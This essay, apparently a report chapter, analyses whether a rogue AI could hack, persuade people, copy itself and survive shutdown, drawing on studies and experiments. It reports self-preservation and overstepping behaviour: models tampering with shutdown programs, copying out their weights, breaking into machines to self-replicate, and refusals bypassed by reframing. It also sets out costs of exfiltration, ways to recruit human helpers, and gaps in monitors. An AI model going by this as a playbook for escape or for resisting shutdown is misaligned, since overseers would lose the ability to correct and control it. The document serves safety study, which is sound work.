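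AI has started to find shortcuts for attacking encryption. On 2 December 2026, American agencies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

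On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the mathematics itself and had always been there. The companies did not name the affected methods. They said that the discoveries posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American government's new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers as well. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

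These discoveries weaken the argument that cryptography will always stop a superintelligence, because AI succeeded where years of human attacks had failed. But they don't show that every method has a shortcut, and people can replace a broken method if they learn about the weakness before an attacker uses it. Old data is harder to protect because an intruder may already have copied it and be waiting for a way to read it.

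Most intruders don't attack encryption. A thief with an employee's password can read the same files as the employee. Sound cryptography means that an AI couldn't open everything, but it protects a company's files only if the company keeps its passwords and keys secure.

Formal verification gives the strongest guarantee. Developers state exactly what a program must do and then prove mathematically that its code does it, with a computer checking every step. The developers of seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system, completed such a proof in 2009. If a proof is correct and rules out a kind of failure, no attacker, however intelligent, can cause it, just as no mathematician can find two even numbers with an odd sum.

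But the proof covers only what the developers thought to specify, and it holds only if the hardware behaves as described. An ordinary computer runs tens of millions of lines of other, unverified code, and its users can still give away their passwords. Proofs have been slow and expensive to write. AI could make them much cheaper, which would help defenders more than attackers.

### AI on the defending side

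Defenders can use AI to look for the same flaws that attackers do. AISI tried this on its own live systems. Several models found critical flaws that its staff had missed, and the most capable models combined several flaws to reach data they had no permission to see. AISI repaired the flaws. Searching the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but also many false alarms. An experienced engineer found that many of the reported problems were less serious than the model had suggested, or impossible to exploit in practice.

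False alarms waste more of a defender's time than an attacker's. An attacker can try each suspected flaw and forget the ones that don't work, but a defender has to examine all of them, repair the real ones without breaking anything, and get the repair onto every affected machine. In May 2026, according to The Next Web, Mythos found 10,000 critical flaws in a single month, and people cannot repair flaws nearly that fast without help.

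Defenders have advantages too. They own the source code, can test software before releasing it, and can change the network whenever they like. If a company repairs a flaw before release, no attacker can use it, and attackers have to find a new flaw whenever an old one stops working. Defenders may also get the best tools first. In August 2026 OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on hacking tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Many defenders had complained that ordinary models kept refusing legitimate work.

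Speed may favour the attackers for now. The Russian-speaking group's agents rewrote its malicious software whenever a security product recognised it, so each detection gave defenders less time than before. Booz Allen says coordinated defences against AI reduced attackers' success by more than 95 per cent in its own tests, but it was advertising those defences. The balance between attackers and defenders will probably vary by organisation. A large technology company can have agents search its code every night, while a small hospital with old equipment and two technicians may take months to install an available fix.

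### Any computer, or enough of them

Nothing in these results supports the strong version. One of the models that solved Zero Energy every time failed all of Irregular's hardest challenges, and the activist with 42 targets got into a third of them, as far as Anthropic could tell. Such failures are only temporary evidence against it, since no model solved The Last Ones until April 2026 and the Astra models solved Zero Energy the first time they attempted it. The better argument is that greater intelligence can find a flaw but can't create one in a system that has none. Very few systems today have none, so a superintelligence might get into nearly every networked computer now in use even though the strong version is false.

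The weak version is true of today's AI when people direct it, mainly because attempts cost so little. Suppose a real company is so much harder to attack than Zero Energy that only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and each attempt costs 168 dollars, the typical cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run. A hundred attempts would cost about 17,000 dollars, while one of the criminals in Anthropic's report hoped to get between 1.5 and 2.5 million dollars for the data from a single break-in.

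A rogue AI would face obstacles that these criminals didn't. It would have to start from computers that its developers control and may be monitoring, and a hundred attempts to break in might alert them. In nearly all the tests and campaigns, a person had also told the model to attack. But during tests in 2026, models from several companies broke into outside systems when nobody had meant them to.

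The protection that the remaining secure computers offer depends on the AI's goal. An AI that wants money or processing power can take it from whichever companies have the weakest defences. In Ricón's story about a department store's records, by contrast, the AI targets someone in the chain of command for American nuclear weapons. One well-defended system or one careful person can stop a plan like that, however many other computers the AI controls.

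## Can an AI talk people into anything?

Stories about rogue AI often use only half a sentence to describe the AI bribing, persuading or blackmailing someone who is in its way. These methods work for different reasons, and an AI could be very good at one and unable to use another.

| Method | Why the person goes along | What the AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | They come to believe that the action is right or useful | Arguments, true or false, and someone who will listen |
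| Bribery | They want the money | Money and a way to pay |
| Threats | They fear what will happen if they refuse | A damaging secret, or some power to do harm |
| Impersonation | They think the request comes from someone entitled to make it | That person's account, voice or manner |
| Attachment | They care about the AI and want to please or protect it | Repeated contact, usually over a long time |

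Criminals can get people to do things without changing their minds. They can trick an employee into transferring money by sounding like the finance director, or pay someone to mix two liquids. Neither takes a special gift for argument, so an AI that can copy a voice or steal money probably could do the same. The strong version of the persuasion assumption is a much bigger claim, that words alone would be enough to persuade anyone.

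### The AI-box experiment

In 2002 Yudkowsky tried to test the strong version with a role-playing game. Some people believed that developers could keep a dangerous AI in a sealed computer and exchange only text with it, since they could always refuse to release it. Yudkowsky answered that an AI much smarter than a human would make them want to release it. In his game, one player plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper. They type to each other in private for at least two hours, and the AI player wins if the gatekeeper decides to let the AI out.

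Under the rules Yudkowsky published, the gatekeeper has to keep talking but can be as stubborn or illogical as they like. The AI player can't bribe or threaten the gatekeeper outside the game, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release phrase doesn't count. Within the game, the AI player can do almost anything, including lie, and decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can just say it has provided one, and both must treat the cure as real. The gatekeeper can't ask friends for advice or refer the decision to a committee.

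Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July. He promised Russell 10 dollars and McFadzean 20 if they refused to release him, but both released him. He later played three more games for much higher stakes, won the first, lost the next two and then stopped. Three wins in five games are compatible with any success rate from about 15 to 95 per cent.

Nobody outside the games knows how Yudkowsky won, because the rules forbid both players to reveal anything except the outcome. He wanted to keep readers from seeing a transcript and deciding that they would never have fallen for it. But the secrecy also keeps them from checking whether he used an argument at all. Other people have played since, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is an account by one of those who gave in. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* describes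 emotional trickery as the way to win, which would mean that at least some players won by something other than reasoning.

The gatekeepers weren't typical guards either. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated sealing an AI in a box and said they couldn't imagine being talked out of it. That makes a win more striking, but it also selects people who take such ideas seriously and enjoy discussing them for hours. A gatekeeper who gives in loses a few dollars and endangers nobody, so the game may be easier for the AI player than the real situation. It is harder in another way, because a real AI might have a real cure to offer. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they do refute the claim that a text conversation can never change the mind of someone who has firmly resolved to refuse.

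### Moving opinions by a few points

Researchers have since measured persuasion in tens of thousands of people. In the usual design, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with an AI model or a person, and rate it again. A control group chats about something unrelated, and the difference between the two groups' ratings is the persuasive effect.

Early AI systems were no more persuasive than people. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, a 2023 analysis by Huang and Wang covered 121 randomised experiments with nearly 54,000 participants and found that AI and human communicators changed attitudes and behaviour about equally. The analysis was too early to include much research on modern chatbots.

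In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

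Opinions about famous politicians moved less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 or 3 points, and about a third of that rise lasted a month. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though it was larger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. Opinions on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs shifted by more than 10 points.

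The difference probably arose because Americans had been hearing about Trump for years and had rarely thought about psychedelics. This would help a rogue AI that needed assistance with something obscure, such as a laboratory procedure. The AI would have more trouble persuading someone who already had a firm view, as a guard presumably would about the duty not to release an AI.

### Debaters and fundraisers

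None of this shows whether AI is more persuasive than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with several groups of people. There were prizes of up to £1,000 for the most persuasive people, who included 56 debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues themselves and researched them for about eight hours. Participants didn't know whether a person or a machine was trying to persuade them.

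| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers and canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best tenth of the public, chosen in a tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 14 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned to spend eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. No one in these groups had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

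The unrestricted models wrote about 294 words per message and answered in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg's team held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, they did no better than the coached debaters, as the row for the slowed-down AI shows. The models' advantage therefore came from saying more in the same conversation, and they don't seem to have understood their listeners better than a champion debater does.

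### Claims, true and false

The AIs mostly made factual claims. In the debater study, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed-down AI about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues had already found the same pattern. It compared eight strategies, and telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values.

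Many people expected AI to persuade by tailoring its message to each person. Tailoring rests on the theory that people respond differently to the same message, but *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that researchers dispute this. In the 2025 study, knowing a participant's views, and in some cases their age, gender and politics, made models less than half a point more persuasive on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But these models knew little about their listeners. Nobody has run such an experiment with an AI that has read ten years of someone's email, as an AI with the weak version of the hacking power might.

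An AI's claims don't have to be true to persuade people. When researchers told GPT-4o to concentrate on information, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other strategies. In the debater study, participants' sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. But when Hackenburg's team told one model to use invented facts in the 2025 study, it became no more persuasive.

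An AI can also argue people into beliefs that are almost certainly false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed then argued for or against it. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12 points, in line with a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. Arguing for it raised belief by 14 points. The ordinary GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and nearly as effectively.

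A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments reduced the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory by about two thirds, while debunking worked almost as well as before. This fits with the importance of claims in persuasion, because far fewer true claims support the idea that aircraft spray mind-controlling chemicals than support higher taxes. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory. Like the safeguards against hacking, these measures protect less against a rogue AI than against human misuse.

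### Signs of a ceiling

Larger models are more persuasive, but the gains are slow. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training a model with ten times as much computing power makes it 1.6 points more persuasive. If that rate continued, another 10 points from size alone would take about two million times as much computing power.

Training methods matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. The team also trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way raised a small open-weight model that someone could run at home from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) made small models more persuasive through reinforcement learning, in test environments built from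 records of people persuading each other. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model could learn to persuade this way without anyone intending it.

The most persuasive combination of factors in the 2025 study would have moved opinions by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who disagreed at the start. That is a large effect for a few minutes of text, but far from the 100 points that the strong version of the claim implies for a determined opponent.

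The effect relies on volume, so it might level off partly because people can't read faster when an AI writes more. In the debater study, six messages of 294 words came to almost 1,800 words, or about seven minutes of reading in a conversation that typically lasted 14. Tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, added about 4 points. Tripling it again would give the reader more than 20 minutes of text, and many would skim it or leave.

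Progress in persuasion has also been much slower than in hacking. The most persuasive standard model in the 2025 study moved opinions by nearly 12 points, and the models in the debater study averaged about 14 on a different set of issues. This is partly because opinion scales have an upper end. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories of communication that predict hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded, but their experiments found no definite ceiling. Nothing resembling Scott Alexander's hypnotic buzzes and hums has turned up so far, though experiments on today's models can't rule out some method of persuasion that only a superintelligence would discover.

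### From opinions to actions

A rogue AI needs people to do things, and a changed opinion doesn't always lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with the models raised the share who signed by 13 percentage points in the first of two experiments and by 20 in the second.

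Of the eight strategies used in the conversations, making factual claims changed opinions the most but was the least effective at getting people to sign, though all eight increased signing. The conversations changed opinions most among people who hadn't supported the cause, but increased signing most among those who already did. An AI looking for helpers might therefore do better to find people who already partly agree with it than to convert its opponents.

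The debater study also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Eighteen professional fundraisers, from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to get participants to donate part of a £1 bonus. The fundraisers increased the average donation by 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence, though participants had very little to give up.

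Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't do much better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests. An experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, comes closer to testing this. Participants earned money for correct quiz answers, while an adviser, either a person with a financial incentive or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes argued for a wrong answer. People answering alone got 70 per cent right, compared with 62 per cent when a human adviser misled them and 55 per cent when Claude did. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was also better than people at misleading, but no better overall.

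Claude's victims lost money by believing it, so the AI did get them to act against their interests. But they didn't know they were doing so, and the human advisers were untrained people recruited online. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction may still hold for people who know they are acting against their interests. That would be little protection in Yudkowsky's story, where the stranger with the beaker doesn't know that mixing the proteins will kill everyone, including the stranger.

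### One chosen person, or any of a thousand

Some participants moved much further than the average of 14 points. When GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory in the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, 7 per cent moved by 40 points or more. In a later experiment, one participant's confidence in a theory about chemical trails rose from 49 to 99 per cent, then fell to 10 per cent after the AI corrected its own false claims.

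In the debater study, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent for the human groups. This is impressive for a 15-minute conversation, but about half of the opponents were not persuaded. If a plan depends on three particular people, and each independently has a 48 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all three agree is 11 per cent. The keeper of a dangerous system would probably also be harder to persuade than someone with a mild opinion about British politics.

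An AI that can use any helper has a good chance of finding one by asking many people. If each of 1,000 people independently has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing, ten will agree on average, and the chance that all of them refuse is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. A human recruiter would need months to hold a thousand serious conversations, but an AI could hold them all at once.

However, the attempts may not be independent. If everybody's messages pass through the same filter, as LeCun expects, a thousand attempts may be no more likely to succeed than one. People also talk to each other, and a single news report could make all thousand wary.

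People who refuse can also endanger the AI by reporting it. Suppose it approaches people one at a time, each has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing, and one report to the authorities is enough to expose the plan. If 1 per cent of those who refuse report it, the AI has about an even chance of finding a helper before somebody does. If 5 per cent report it, the chance falls to 17 per cent, and if 0.1 per cent do, it rises to 91 per cent. The chance depends on how many people agree for each one who reports the AI, and approaching more people doesn't improve that ratio. An AI can improve it by asking for something that looks innocent. Few people would call the police about an offer of a hundred dollars to mix two liquids, but many would if a stranger asked them to help a computer program escape.

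### Resistance and attachment

Sceptics can point out that researchers paid the participants to sit through a conversation, whereas in ordinary life, as Vargiu and Nai note, people can ignore a chatbot or hear the other side. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence on persuasion as only "weakly plausible", partly because it comes from such narrow settings. People also resist when they suspect a motive. In the experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT defended economists' views against common misconceptions and was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. Just knowing that they are talking to a machine seems to protect people less, since the voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that an AI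 would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

Most of the effect also wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the conversations about politics, the AI's effect had shrunk from 13 points to 2, and the debaters and other human persuaders no longer had any detectable effect. This is reassuring about elections, but less so about requests that people can carry out immediately.

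People who worry about AI persuasion reply to the sceptics that a rogue AI needn't rely on one conversation with a stranger. Many people talk to the same chatbot every day, tell it about their problems and come to trust it. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only strangers, and that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. They leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

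The quiz experiment hints at how repeated contact affects an AI's persuasiveness, though it lasted only ten questions. At first, people followed Claude's advice more often than the human advisers' by about 13 percentage points, and this lead shrank by about one point with every question. The decline was clear only when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. After participants had confidently seen through one of these attempts, they followed Claude's advice 60 per cent of the time, down from 73 per cent. Repeated contact therefore makes an AI that lies carelessly less persuasive, but it might not weaken one that gave good advice for a year and lied once.

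Agreeing with people helps too. Participants in the conspiracy experiments rated the AI as more collaborative when it supported the theory they had brought up than when it argued against it. Their trust in AI rose in both cases. A chatbot that always takes its user's side could build a good deal of trust before asking for anything.

Some people have already acted on behalf of a chatbot. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that its language model LaMDA was conscious. He invited a lawyer to talk to it, made his claims public and lost his job. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained, some of them mourning it as a friend, that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Neither system is known to have tried to win this loyalty, and neither case involved anything like helping an AI escape. But a rogue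 AI would look for an insider like Lemoine, who took LaMDA's side against his employer.

He was also self-selected from among many thousands of engineers at Google. An AI that needs a particular person's help can't count on that person being lonely, sympathetic or even willing to chat. If it does befriend them, it may have to keep up the friendship for months without anyone discovering what it is doing or switching it off.

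## Can an AI copy itself and survive being shut down?

An AI whose plan takes months has to keep running for months. It might block attempts to switch it off, or it might already have a copy running on another machine when an attempt succeeds. Blocking alone gives it little protection, because a program that ignores a shutdown command still stops when somebody cuts the power to its machine, while a copy on another machine keeps running.

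To survive through copies, an AI would have to solve six problems, and only some of them are about software.

| Problem | Kind | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the weights | Software | A closed model's weights sit on servers that its developer guards. Anyone can download an open-weight model. |
| Moving them | Software and physical | The file is very large, and the connection limits how fast it can travel. |
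| Finding hardware | Physical | Few computers have enough of the right kind of memory. |
| Paying for it | Economic | Rent or electricity costs money every month, unless somebody else is paying without knowing it. |
| Staying unnoticed | Software and economic | Owners of expensive machines look at their logs and bills. |
| Outlasting a coordinated effort at removal | All three | New copies have to appear faster than people delete old ones. |

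Greater intelligence would help an AI most with the software. It would help less with the other requirements, because intelligence can't add memory to a machine that has too little. The AI could still reduce how much memory it needs, for example by storing its weights less precisely, which shrinks the file but makes the AI somewhat less capable.

### The cost of one copy

If each parameter, or weight, takes up one byte, a model with one trillion parameters fills a terabyte, which is eight trillion bits. Sending that file over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. To run, the model has to fit into the memory of specialised processors. If each processor holds 80 gigabytes, the copy needs at least 13 of them, and in practice a few more, because the model also needs memory for calculations in progress.

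*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American non-profit Palisade Research, puts the rent for two H100 processors at 5 to 8 dollars an hour. At that rate, thirteen would cost about 33 to 52 dollars an hour. The study also used Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 27 billion parameters. It runs on a single older processor that rents for 1 or 2 dollars an hour.

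| | One trillion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| File size at one byte each | 1,000 gigabytes | 27 gigabytes |
| Time to send at one gigabit a second | 2 hours 13 minutes | under 4 minutes |
| Processors with 80 gigabytes of memory | at least 13 | 1 |
| Rent per hour | $33–52 | $1–2 |
| Rent per year | about $285,000–456,000 | about $9,000–18,000 |

A successful criminal could afford to run either model. The data thief who hoped for at least 1.5 million dollars from a single break-in could have kept one copy of the larger model running for more than three years with that money.

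The transfer time matters mainly because it gives the developer a chance to notice the copying. The developer can lengthen it by limiting how fast data can leave its network. At ten megabits a second, the terabyte would take more than nine days to transfer.

The models that are best at hacking and planning also tend to be the hardest to find hardware for. A small model is easy to copy and hide but less able to keep itself running. This trade-off is becoming less reassuring because small models keep improving. Qwen3.6-27B is already small enough to run on a top-end gaming computer if its weights are stored compactly.

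### Copying on instruction

In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that AI systems could already copy themselves. They tested 32 systems, each with access to the weights of the model it was built on. They gave each system the login details for a second machine and told it to set up a running copy of itself there. The system had to work out the steps, transfer its weights and supporting software, install whatever was missing and start the copy. A trial succeeded if the copy then answered a greeting.

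Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two succeeded seven times. One of the eleven used a model with only 14 billion parameters. Some of the other 21 may also have been capable of occasional success, because a system with a one-in-ten chance of succeeding in each trial has about a 35 per cent chance of failing all ten.

Both "machines" were containers, separate software environments on one physical server, so the weights never crossed the internet. The second container already had a suitable processor, and nobody tried to stop the copying within the time limit, which was two hours for the larger models.

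RepliBench, a set of tests published by the UK AI Security Institute the following month, gave a less alarming picture. It split replication into 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's computers, setting up a copy and keeping it running. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20. But the institute counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts worked. If the attempts are independent, a model needs only a 7 per cent chance on each to reach 50 per cent over ten. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat, as they struggled to pass cloud companies' identity checks and to make copies that would last.

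Uuk and colleagues give the claim that AI can replicate autonomously their lowest grade, "speculative", because they count Pan's study as weak evidence for it and RepliBench as weak evidence against it. But the two results are compatible. Pan's team tested the whole process but made the hardest parts easy by giving the systems their weights and a machine to use, so a system could succeed without being able to rent a server. RepliBench included harder parts but tested them separately, so it could not show whether a model would get through all of them in a row.

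Palisade's May 2026 study removed one of these gaps by making the models break into the second machine. The model had to find a flaw planted in a web application on that machine, use it to get login details, take control of the machine, and install a working copy of an AI model along with its software and instructions. Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models can't reach their own weights, which stay on their companies' servers, so Air and colleagues had them copy a Qwen model instead.

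| Model | Took control of the machine | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

Nearly all the improvement in the Claude models was in the steps that follow breaking into a machine. Opus 4 got into every machine but usually failed to transfer the files or start the copy. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 usually managed both. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 left a working copy in 33 per cent of runs, while GPT-5 never did.

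These percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 times, and its success rate falls to 15 per cent if refusals count as failures. The refusals were inconsistent, and Air's team could often avoid them by describing the task as a security exercise or a safety test.

The copies could also make further copies. The team gave Qwen3.6-27B one set of instructions on a rented machine in Canada. The model broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland reached one in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and each machine had a different flaw. The team then stopped the experiment. The team describes one completed run, so the success rate for such chains is unknown.

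### What a prepared test leaves out

Real servers seldom resemble Palisade's targets. Each target had a single, simple flaw and no defences, and its application stored login details that real applications rarely hold. The model also had the target's address, and the target had the processors and disk space the copy needed. Only a small share of the servers on the internet have such processors. Air and colleagues think finding one of these servers that is both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

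A model that is better than Qwen3.6-27B at getting past real defences probably can't copy its own weights to another machine. The Astra models that solved the UK institute's hardest hacking range would first have to steal their weights from OpenAI. They could instead install an open-weight model and give it their instructions, much as Opus 4.6 did with Qwen. A weaker agent would then pursue the same task, but this is more like leaving an assistant behind than surviving.

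All of these models were also instructed to copy something. Air and colleagues cite a report from the UK institute, whose measure of replication ability rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. The institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. Other researchers have provoked attempts in staged situations. In one experiment, they trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took an apparent opportunity to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training.

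Pan and colleagues report that a system copied itself "without explicit instructions", although its instructions came close to asking for this. They asked it to read a notice saying that an upgrade would permanently shut it down, and to try to keep itself running during the upgrade. It copied itself to a new server. This shows that a model can arrive at copying as a means to another goal, as a rogue AI might, but not that the model had any wish of its own to continue.

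### Ordering a model to stop

Palisade's best-known experiment, from 2025, tested whether models would let themselves be switched off. A model worked through a series of maths problems by typing commands. After a few problems, it received a warning that requesting the next problem would shut down the machine. The model could request it anyway and leave its task unfinished, or it could tamper with the shutdown program. OpenAI's o3 often tampered with the program, sometimes even when told to allow a shutdown.

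Palisade found that o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sabotaged a shutdown in 23 per cent of 1,000 runs when it had been instructed to allow it. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a replication by a participant who found a rate of about 15 per cent in 100 runs.

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suggests that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance to shutdown. The team rebuilt the test for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a stricter measure, counting anything except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply. When told in advance to allow the shutdown, Gemini complied in 84 per cent of 1,000 runs. When the team added that this instruction took precedence over all others, Gemini complied every time, even when told that a newer model would replace it and that its files would be wiped. The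 same wording worked every time on o3 and o4-mini, and BlueDot's participant also saw no sabotage with it.

When Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning cited the need to finish the maths or save its progress. It also often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. All three models complied when the shutdown came after the answers were in. DeepMind's team concluded that the models were trying to resolve conflicting instructions and that the test gave little evidence of a drive to survive.

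A model that never fails in 1,000 runs could still have a failure rate as high as about 0.3 per cent. The results also depend on how the instructions are worded. Palisade had tried clearer instructions, which reduced the models' resistance to shutdown but did not eliminate it, and DeepMind's team confirmed that these worked less well than DeepMind's own. Palisade's researchers agree that the models resisted mostly to complete their task, and say they never claimed otherwise.

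People still disagree about what this implies. One critic of DeepMind's post replied that resisting shutdown to finish a task is what safety researchers have long feared, since staying in operation is useful for almost any task. The critic added that developers can forbid the harmful shortcuts they think of, but won't think of all of them. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a model may resist a shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, without having a general tendency to preserve itself, and that the experiment was evidence only that models do the first.

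Both points seem right. A model that resists shutdown only to finish its job could still cause trouble if the job lasts for months and nobody has told it what to do about shutdowns. An explicit rule removes most of the problem if the model follows its instructions, but a rogue AI might not.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' bias against being replaced persisted even when they were explicitly told to accept replacement. Calling the successor a "competitor" increased the bias by 5 percentage points. Calling it a fine-tuned version of the same model reduced the bias by 9 points, or by 17 in models that reason before answering. Because the bias changes with the label, it is hard to tell whether models have a stable preference or are playing a role that the wording suggests. The results also suggest that some models might resist a successor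 less if they regarded it as a continuation of themselves.

### Who can pull the plug

The models in the shutdown experiments could tamper only with a program inside a sandbox, and the researchers could end a run at any time. Developers have less control over agents in use. Large models run on many machines, so they have no single off switch, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Companies instead try to detect dangerous behaviour early, stop the agent and cut off the resources it needs.

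At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff if something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, and OpenAI wants to make the shutdown fully automatic for severe cases. Half an hour gives staff little time to investigate, but an agent can do a lot in that time. In Palisade's tests, one replication took between 30 and 60 minutes.

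The monitors also miss some attacks, and a missed attack won't prompt anyone to shut the agent down. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring detected eight of the attacks every time and never detected 20 of them.

Other switches cut off an agent's resources. A product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, blocks an agent's credentials, so the agent can keep running but can't access anything. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would work only with a valid licence, which the issuer could withhold. Every country with advanced chips would have to cooperate, and the mechanism would have to withstand determined attempts to bypass it. If the licensing scheme worked, it would also stop stolen copies, which a developer's own switches can't do.

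### Rogue replication

METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, described in 2024 what might happen if copies escaped such controls. In its "rogue replication" threat model, agents with no owner acquire resources for themselves and evade shutdown. The weights might get out through theft, deliberate release or the model's own actions. The agents then earn or steal money and spend it on processors for more copies, which bring in more money.

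Pan and colleagues quote METR's main reason for concern about replication, which is that a misaligned AI can do only limited harm while people can easily catch it and switch it off. Replication would raise that limit, but it wouldn't by itself give an AI a plan or a weapon.

At the rents worked out above, a population of rogue agents that made 100 million dollars a year from fraud and spent it all on renting processors could run about 220 to 350 copies of the trillion-parameter model, or about 5,700 to 11,400 of the small one. Each copy can do many tasks at once, so this would be a formidable criminal organisation. But even if it rented only the cheaper, older processors, it would have fewer than 12,000, while a single large data centre can have more than 100,000. Rogue agents would fall further behind the legitimate companies unless they grew very quickly or those companies' own systems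 joined them.

The agents may also be easiest to stop when they pay for computing power. Police have trouble preventing online fraud, but relatively few companies rent out large numbers of advanced processors, and governments could require those companies to check who their customers are. The agents might respond by using shell companies, hiring people or buying gaming computers one at a time. These methods would make them harder to find but would also slow their growth.

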